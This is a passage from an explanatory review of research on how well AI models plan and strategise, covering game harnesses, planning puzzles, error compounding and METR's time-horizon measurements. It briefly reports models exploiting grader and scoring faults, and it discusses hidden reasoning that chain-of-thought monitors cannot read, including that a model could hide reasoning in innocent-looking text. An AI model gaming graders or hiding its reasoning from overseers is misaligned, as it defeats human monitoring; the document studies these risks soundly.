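In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on an open-source version of Civilization. The player runs an empire and divides one pool of resources among technology, government, diplomacy, cities, expansion and the military. Games lasted up to 150 turns on a small map, with two built-in computer opponents plus barbarians and pirates. Every system in the main comparison used the same model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, so only the harness differed.

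Language models in earlier harnesses received positions as raw coordinates and often missed an approaching enemy. They also planned everything at once, so when an army was at the border, they neglected granaries and marketplaces that would have helped them later. SAGA's code turns coordinates into short sentences about distance, direction and threat. Its planner looks up details only when it needs them and writes a separate plan for each area. Every six turns, SAGA makes further calls to the model to review progress and set goals with deadlines, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

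SAGA averaged 60.7 points over ten games, and the best of five rival harnesses averaged 47.8. Scores varied so much from game to game that this lead could be chance (p = 0.06). Its lead in buildings, 16.3 against 7.5 at most, was significant against every rival. The ablations gave these averages:

| Version | Score | Technologies | Buildings | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAGA | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
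| Raw map data in place of descriptions | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| No looking up of details | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| No regular reviews and goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck lies less in reasoning ability than in how the harness organises information. The map descriptions and lookups support this, since they mostly help the model perceive its situation and find relevant information. But without the regular goals, the model abandoned research halfway and switched production before buildings were finished, though its army did at least as well as it did with them. That looks like a failure of planning, which SAGA works around with a schedule that people designed. The prompts also contain strategic advice from human experts, which Jin and colleagues consider necessary.

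The underlying model also matters. With the much weaker GPT-4o mini, SAGA scored 51.2 and the better of two rival harnesses scored 28.8. Switching to Doubao raised the best rival score by about 19 points but SAGA's by only about 10. The harness therefore seems to matter less with stronger models, though this is a rough estimate based on ten games per system. The comparison has no human baseline, so it is unknown how any of these systems would fare against a person.

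SAGA also improved with practice, without being retrained between games. After each game, the model wrote an analysis of what had gone right and wrong, which shaped its goals in the next game. Over five games, SAGA's score rose from 57 to 90, and the scores of two rivals with the same feature rose from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80.

Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, attribute poor play to strategic drift, in which an agent reacts to its immediate situation and neglects its larger aim. Their system, EpicStar, plays the real-time war game StarCraft II by retrieving similar moments from games that ended in victory. With GPT-4 Turbo, it won 75% of games against a built-in opponent of roughly entry-level human strength, compared with 60% for an earlier harness. Against the next level of opponent, about as strong as an above-average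 player, its best result was 30%, with GPT-4o mini. That fell to 17.5% when the model could not add its own moves to the retrieved ones.

The paper's title is out of date, since Wu and Hu first presented the work at a 2025 workshop and tested nothing newer than GPT-4o. Their evidence that memory helps is also weaker than it looks. A scripted program, not the language model, played the winning games in the memory bank, so EpicStar may do better simply because it copies a competent player. When Jin and colleagues rebuilt EpicStar for Civilization and let it learn across games, its score fell from 23 to 17.

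### Earthborne Rangers

The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from games without an intelligent opponent, so it bears on planning more than on strategy. One such game is Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness. The player builds a deck, pursues objectives and avoids "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so the cards serve as health, time and resources. The research group Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure and almost entirely text-based, so memorised strategies are unlikely to raise a model's score and poor vision is unlikely to lower it. The test covers the first five days of the campaign and up to 21 objectives, and takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model normally gets ten attempts and takes notes, and only the better of its last two attempts counts.

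In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 attempts and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. They also stuck to a few types of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

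The researchers then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, which added between 2 and 3.5 objectives. The guide should have closed most of the gap if the models had only been bad at working out lessons for themselves, so they were also bad at carrying out good advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Memory can matter about as much. When a record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and changing how soon this happens moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. But the July tests had already used the setting that suited GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the timing of summaries doesn't explain their poor results.

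Those findings did not last long. According to Epoch AI's page on the researcher Benjamin Ou, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the card let the model bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the test is meant to measure. Earlier models had used the card without recognising its potential, while the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card, which makes the benchmark a better test of all-round play, but finding the exploit is about as good an example of strategic insight as these tests have produced.

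The human baseline comes from 13 people the researchers knew, who had the same rules as the models, a similar text interface and up to 60 paid hours. Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best one. The models have also begun to learn from practice, which made the July headline obsolete within half a year. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives in one setting with ten attempts than with two. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts.

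### When the interface hides the planner

The same model can score very differently depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. The lower score alone would have understated how well the model could plan.

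Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting scripted enemies, helps to separate a model's planning from its ability to operate a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. The screen and controls are the same at both levels, so trouble with the controls can't account for much of the drop, most of which must come from worse decisions when there is less room for error.

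The game is nearly ten years old, and the models' training data includes a great deal about it. The researchers therefore also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. On the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35% of runs and top players won about 95%.

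## Reasoning models on planning puzzles

A card game like Slay the Spire tests planning together with luck, memory and knowledge of the cards. Planning puzzles remove most of these other factors. They involve no opponent or chance, and a short program can check whether a plan reaches its goal. Researchers have given such puzzles to successive language models since 2022, so the results also show how quickly the models have improved.

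### Training a model to think for longer

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of the current reasoning models. On the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, the earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more training and more time spent reasoning, but each equal gain required multiplying the computation, as in the board games.

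OpenAI kept most of o1's method secret. According to *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, o1 searches within its own text, without an explicit search algorithm like AlphaZero's. It tries an approach, detects when it fails and tries another.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, saw no human examples of reasoning during its reinforcement learning. For each question it wrote 16 attempts, and a simple rule gave each one a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer. (For programming problems, the rule ran the code against tests.) Training then compared the attempts with one another:

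advantage = (*r* − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training doesn't grade the intermediate steps separately, so it makes all the text of the correct attempts more likely and all the text of the wrong ones less likely.

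If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. It can therefore learn only from puzzles it already solves occasionally. This is an extreme case of the problem Chen and colleagues found with long tasks.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over roughly five million attempts. Its answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. It began to check its work and look for alternatives. Some of the progress was sudden because the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer late in training, which made both accuracy and length jump.

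DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. They used such graders to make the later model R1 more helpful in general conversation, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because longer use risked the same problem. This problem is a serious obstacle to training models to strategise in the same way. No simple rule can mark a plan for entering the Polish market right or wrong, so the grader would have to be a person or another model, and a person would be far too slow to grade five million attempts.

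### Blocksworld before and after o1

Blocksworld is one of the oldest planning puzzles in AI. The planner must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time. If block A sits on block B and the goal is B on A, the plan has four steps: lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B, and place it on A. PlanBench, a set of tests from Arizona State University, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps.

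In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with ten models not trained in long reasoning. They also disguised the problems by renaming the objects and actions, first with other words and then with random strings, while keeping the underlying puzzle the same. They used Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, as the reference.

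| Version of the 600 problems | Best model without long reasoning | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 62.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Disguised with other words | 4.3% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |

The first column supports the researchers' long-standing argument that ordinary language models mostly retrieve something similar to their training data. Changing the names should barely affect a system that understands the puzzle. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 the key for translating the disguised words back, it solved only 10% of the problems. o1-preview's results are harder to explain as retrieval, since it solved more than a third of the problems written in random strings. However, the disguise still lowered its score by more than half.

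o1-preview also did much worse on longer problems. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the model seemed to have a cap on how long it could reason, which may have lowered this score. They also gave it 100 small problems that had no solution. It recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, and for 54 it produced a complete plan that could not work. This would be a serious weakness in a strategist, who needs to tell managers when a goal is impossible.

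*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a later version of the study, reports the same pattern on its other planning puzzle, a set of delivery problems called Logistics. On these, o1-preview solved 94% in ordinary wording and 52% in disguised wording.

Another objection was speed and price. OpenAI's model took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer and guaranteed correct answers. Fast Downward is the better choice for Blocksworld alone, but it needs someone to describe the problem in a formal language first, whereas a language model can start from ordinary text.

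### A match with specialised planners

The next generation of models did much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which researchers' planning programs compete. The tasks include stacking blocks, running an elevator, painting floor tiles and coordinating planetary rovers. They are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and plans of more than a thousand steps. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

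| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the names makes no difference to conventional planners, because they treat every name as an arbitrary symbol. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised, compared with 53 fewer for GPT-5. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, for example by working out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. Memory may have helped it in those domains. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, so memory can't account for most of its performance.

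Gemini's overall win over Scorpion Maidu is narrow and depends on the mix of puzzles. Gemini was ahead in four domains, especially those with repetitive action patterns, and behind in the other four. In the rovers domain it solved 16 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31. Using the best of the three conventional planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini's 245. Any valid plan counted, whatever its length. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch, which wastes moves. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of chips.

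OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, released that August, solved 205. Much of this apparent four-month leap is the difference between fast judgement and slow reasoning, because GPT-4.1 wasn't a reasoning model and the comparison skips o1 and its successors, which came out between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. Progress was still fast over the longer period. In September 2024 the best reasoning model failed most Blocksworld problems of 20 to 40 steps, and less than a year later GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps.

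The comparison includes no people. Specialised programs could already solve many of these puzzles in seconds, so the new finding is that a general-purpose model can match those programs.

### Lost in a corridor

Results on a much simpler puzzle seem to contradict these. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced the game to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. It tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and the open model gpt-oss-120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long. Accuracy fell steeply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and the models failed completely in the longest corridors.

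Monti and colleagues' analysis points mostly to the models miscounting the squares, although they suggest a fundamental limit on how far ahead the models can plan. If a model has a small chance of losing count at each square, its chance of getting the total right shrinks with every extra square. In some attempts, the models also repeated the same move or thought until they reached the output limit.

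A further experiment suggests that miscounting is a better explanation than limited foresight. The researchers let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor to a conventional planning program and use the program's solution, which should have removed any limit on foresight. Accuracy improved only modestly. The model often gave the wrong corridor length, so the program's solution was correct for the corridor described but not for the actual one. Vertical corridors, in which every square is on a new line of text, were especially hard. Raw map data caused similar trouble in Civilization.

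So the 25-move limit is weak evidence of how far ahead reasoning models in general can plan. The tests used small or older models and an awkward way of drawing the map, and Monti and colleagues warn that success or failure in corridors may not carry over to richer problems. The finding still matters to anyone who relies on such a model, because a plan based on the wrong corridor length fails even if it has no other mistakes.

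### Early commitments

The puzzles in *SokoBench* contain no wrong moves that look attractive. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study planning problems where the planner has to reject an attractive first step. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a rule: score each available action by how good it looks now, take the highest-scoring one, and repeat. Under this rule, later outcomes can't change the first action's score.

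Their proof that this rule can fail badly needs only two actions. Suppose the Danish bicycle maker can sign up a distributor, which scores 0.8, or open a shop, which scores 0.6. Neither earns anything in the first year. In the second year, the shop earns a million euros and the distributor still earns nothing. A company following the rule would sign up the distributor and earn nothing. It would do the same if the shop earned a billion, so there is no limit to how much it can lose.

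Keeping several plans open doesn't solve this. A program that always keeps the two highest-scoring options will drop the shop in the first round if two dead ends score higher. It needs to work out what happens after each first step and adjust that step's score to match.

Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. Some first links were deliberate traps, which looked relevant but led to poor results. They compared ordinary step-by-step choice with their own method, FLARE:

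1. A language model proposes a few possible actions.
2. The program simulates where they lead, by default three steps ahead.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores them.
4. Each score flows back to the first action on its path.
5. The agent takes the best first action, then plans again from the new position.

This is close to AlphaZero's tree search, with a language model in place of the trained policy and value. The step-by-step agent fell into a trap at the first step 55.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for FLARE. After a first mistake, the step-by-step agent recovered in 5.4% of cases and FLARE in 29.7%. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a trap, so most of the harm came from the first choice. On the hardest set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8%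 to 71.8%.

A planner that looks *k* steps ahead cannot account for a reward at step *k* + 1, and Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case its losses grow in proportion to task length divided by *k* + 1. Looking three steps ahead would not reveal that a lease will cause a problem hundreds of decisions later. Lookahead also needs a way to simulate the future, the same requirement that limits AlphaZero outside board games.

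The title is too broad if it refers to reasoning models. A chain of thought can itself contain lookahead ("if we sign with this distributor, we can't sell online later"), and the proof covers only a rule that ignores such consequences. The main experiments used Llama models and GPT-4o, which had no reinforcement learning for long reasoning. In one comparison on simulated household tasks, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, and FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. Training had apparently given that agent nearly all the benefit of an explicit search, at least on tasks of this length.

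### Why small gains can look sudden

If a system completes each step of a task with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. To find how many steps it can complete with probability *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. The numbers grow quickly:

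| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 95% |

Raising the per-step success rate *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it takes a model from almost always failing a 500-step task to usually succeeding. When *p* is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially without any breakthrough.

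People who track the error rate can see such a change coming, but a regulator or a competitor usually sees only whether the system completes 500-step jobs, and so sees years of failure and then success. The formula does not predict how hard it will be to halve the error rate again. Under the same formula, the number of steps a system can manage depends heavily on the reliability required. A system that can manage 693 steps half the time can manage only 105 if it has to succeed nine times in ten.

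### When one error leads to another

The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. To test how real models depart from these assumptions, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns.

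Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the formula is too optimistic under these conditions. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made at turn 100. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a text full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

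Reasoning models largely did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring to earlier answers.

Differences in step difficulty are another problem for the formula, as the Blocksworld results show. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the small problems. Even if all of those had needed only two steps, a constant error rate per step would predict 64% success on 40-step plans, but the model solved only 23.6% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. Adding blocks must have made each step harder or caused the model to hit its cap on reasoning. Traps like the distributor contract break the assumption differently, because one early choice can matter more than everything after it.

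A planner that can notice and undo its mistakes may complete far more steps than we would expect from its error rate. This helps in software, where an agent can run a test and restore an earlier version, but much less with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a company signing a lease.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and measured how many of the corresponding numbers they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But carrying out a plan is only part of planning. Although GPT-5 could add up 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved only 205 tasks to Gemini's 161 in the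 comparison with conventional planners.

### Planning without written steps

Fast judgement involves some planning, even though it fails at adding seven numbers in one go. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found this when researchers asked the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the line, it had internal activity that represented "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end.

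To test whether this activity guided the writing, the researchers changed it. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study and calls the method circuit tracing. Anthropic also used it to follow a two-step inference. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" activity with "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

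This is planning in the sense that the model chooses early words to set up a later one, but the horizon is a single line of verse. The method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it can show that some planning takes place but not how much.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 reached 50% success on questions that take a person about three minutes. The question length at which models reach 50% success has doubled roughly every 373 days, though the uncertainty is wide, from 167 to 691 days. An AI model estimated some of the human times, and some questions test knowledge more than reasoning.

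Models are therefore starting to solve by fast judgement problems that once needed slow reasoning, as happened in Hex. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for planning tasks with random names than for the same tasks with ordinary names, which suggests that familiar words let it skip some of the work. But slow reasoning is improving faster, with a comparable doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. If both trends are right, the ratio between what models can do with and without written reasoning doubles about once a year. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different kinds of tasks.

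The gap matters for safety because people can read a chain of thought and may catch a harmful plan in it, but they can't read a plan that forms inside the network. Ward and colleagues judge that three minutes' worth of hidden reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction, but probably not for a complex long-term plan to gain power. If their trend continues, hidden reasoning would reach about 25 minutes' worth by 2030. They regard their measurements as a lower bound, since a model could learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent.

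## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

Ward and colleagues expressed hidden reasoning in minutes of human work, a unit from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unit because benchmark scores are hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. Few people could name a job that a model can newly do when its test score rises from 60% to 70%, but a manager can picture the change from ten-minute tasks to hour-long ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart of these task lengths, known as time horizons, with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

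### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR's main set of tests has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
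2. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a fault in the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the task's length in minutes, *t*.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic one:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and the horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β.

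In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A curve with values of about 4.0 for α and 0.565 for β reproduces both figures, and gives GPT-5 a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task in METR's suite is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who knew the code might need much less time.

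For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The later steps of a long task depend on the earlier ones, so the measure has some relevance to planning.

### From seven months to 3.6

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR replaced some faulty tasks and added more long ones, which made recent growth look faster. The fourth row below shows a further update from February, which the blogger akimakimov records in *AGI Progress Journal*.

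| Tasks and models | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| February 2026 update, models since 2023 | 123 days | 100–149 days |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | – |

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is faster than most earlier estimates but slower than the 89 days measured in January for models since 2024, so it is not evidence of a new acceleration during 2026. It is still very fast, multiplying the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

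The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend:

| Model | 50% horizon, January 2026 tasks | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

GPT-5's measured time horizon was 55% longer on METR's January tasks than on the original ones, although the model hadn't changed. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates of how long the rest would take them.

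ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor changes the horizons but not how fast they double. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR had found stronger people for its harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

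Forecasters have had trouble predicting how quickly AI will progress. When Opus 4.5 was the leading model, a METR staff member guessed that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the forecaster abandoned the guess after two months because Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and ten months of 2026 remained for further progress.

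A test with so few unsolved tasks can't measure stronger models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. It has since used other evidence as well. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one machine-learning task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on reports from Anthropic and its researchers.

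### Seven doublings to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so an AI system with a 16-hour horizon is about seven doublings (a factor of 128) away from a one-year horizon. Seven doublings would take 25 months at 3.6 months each, or 49 months at seven months each. Counting from May 2026, when METR's chart reached its limit, a one-year horizon would arrive in mid-2028 on the fast trend and mid-2030 on the slow one.

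Two years is a large difference for a government that has to pass a law. But both dates are near enough that the exact doubling time matters less than whether the trend line is meaningful for tasks that long. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught".

METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who talks to a manager every week, or it might be able to do the whole job with no contact. The suite includes no tasks with repeated human feedback, so METR can't say which of these a three-year horizon would mean. METR also never defined precisely what population of tasks its suite represents, and different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

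The time horizon might also start to grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so this would have to happen at some point, though nobody knows when. The METR note mentions a forecasting model in which changing this assumption alone moves the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

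### Success four times in five

A company that delegates work usually wants better than even odds. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that predicts how much shorter the tasks must then be. It is the step-error formula from the planning puzzles with minutes of human time in place of steps, so an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

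*p* = 0.5^(*t* ÷ H)

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = H × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about 0.32 × H. An agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of a little over three hours at 80% and about nine minutes at 99%.

For GPT-5, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 25 minutes. This mismatch is weak evidence against his model, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change in performance on very long tasks can shift the 80% point. The METR note warns against treating that point as an independent measurement.

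METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the wider data. When an agent attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

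So the agent fails mainly because some tasks are beyond it, rather than because of chance errors that could happen at any minute. Ord's model may still describe what happens within a single task, with each task having its own failure rate. But trying again to get past the 50% mark won't help on the one-third of tasks that the agent always fails.

### A tenfold rise is not always the same size

In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and student ability at the same time. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI.

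The curve is close to straight over most of its length, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI systems, a typical half-hour task was barely harder than a typical two-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new method was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to, on all 12 measures the statisticians tried. Most of the improvement was in predictions for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

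Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, so METR's chart seems to track ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so extrapolating further depends on how quickly tasks beyond that length get harder for AI. If 200-hour projects were barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, the horizon would rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If they involved some new difficulty, such as keeping a team in agreement, the horizon could stall for years while the models continued to improve.

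### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

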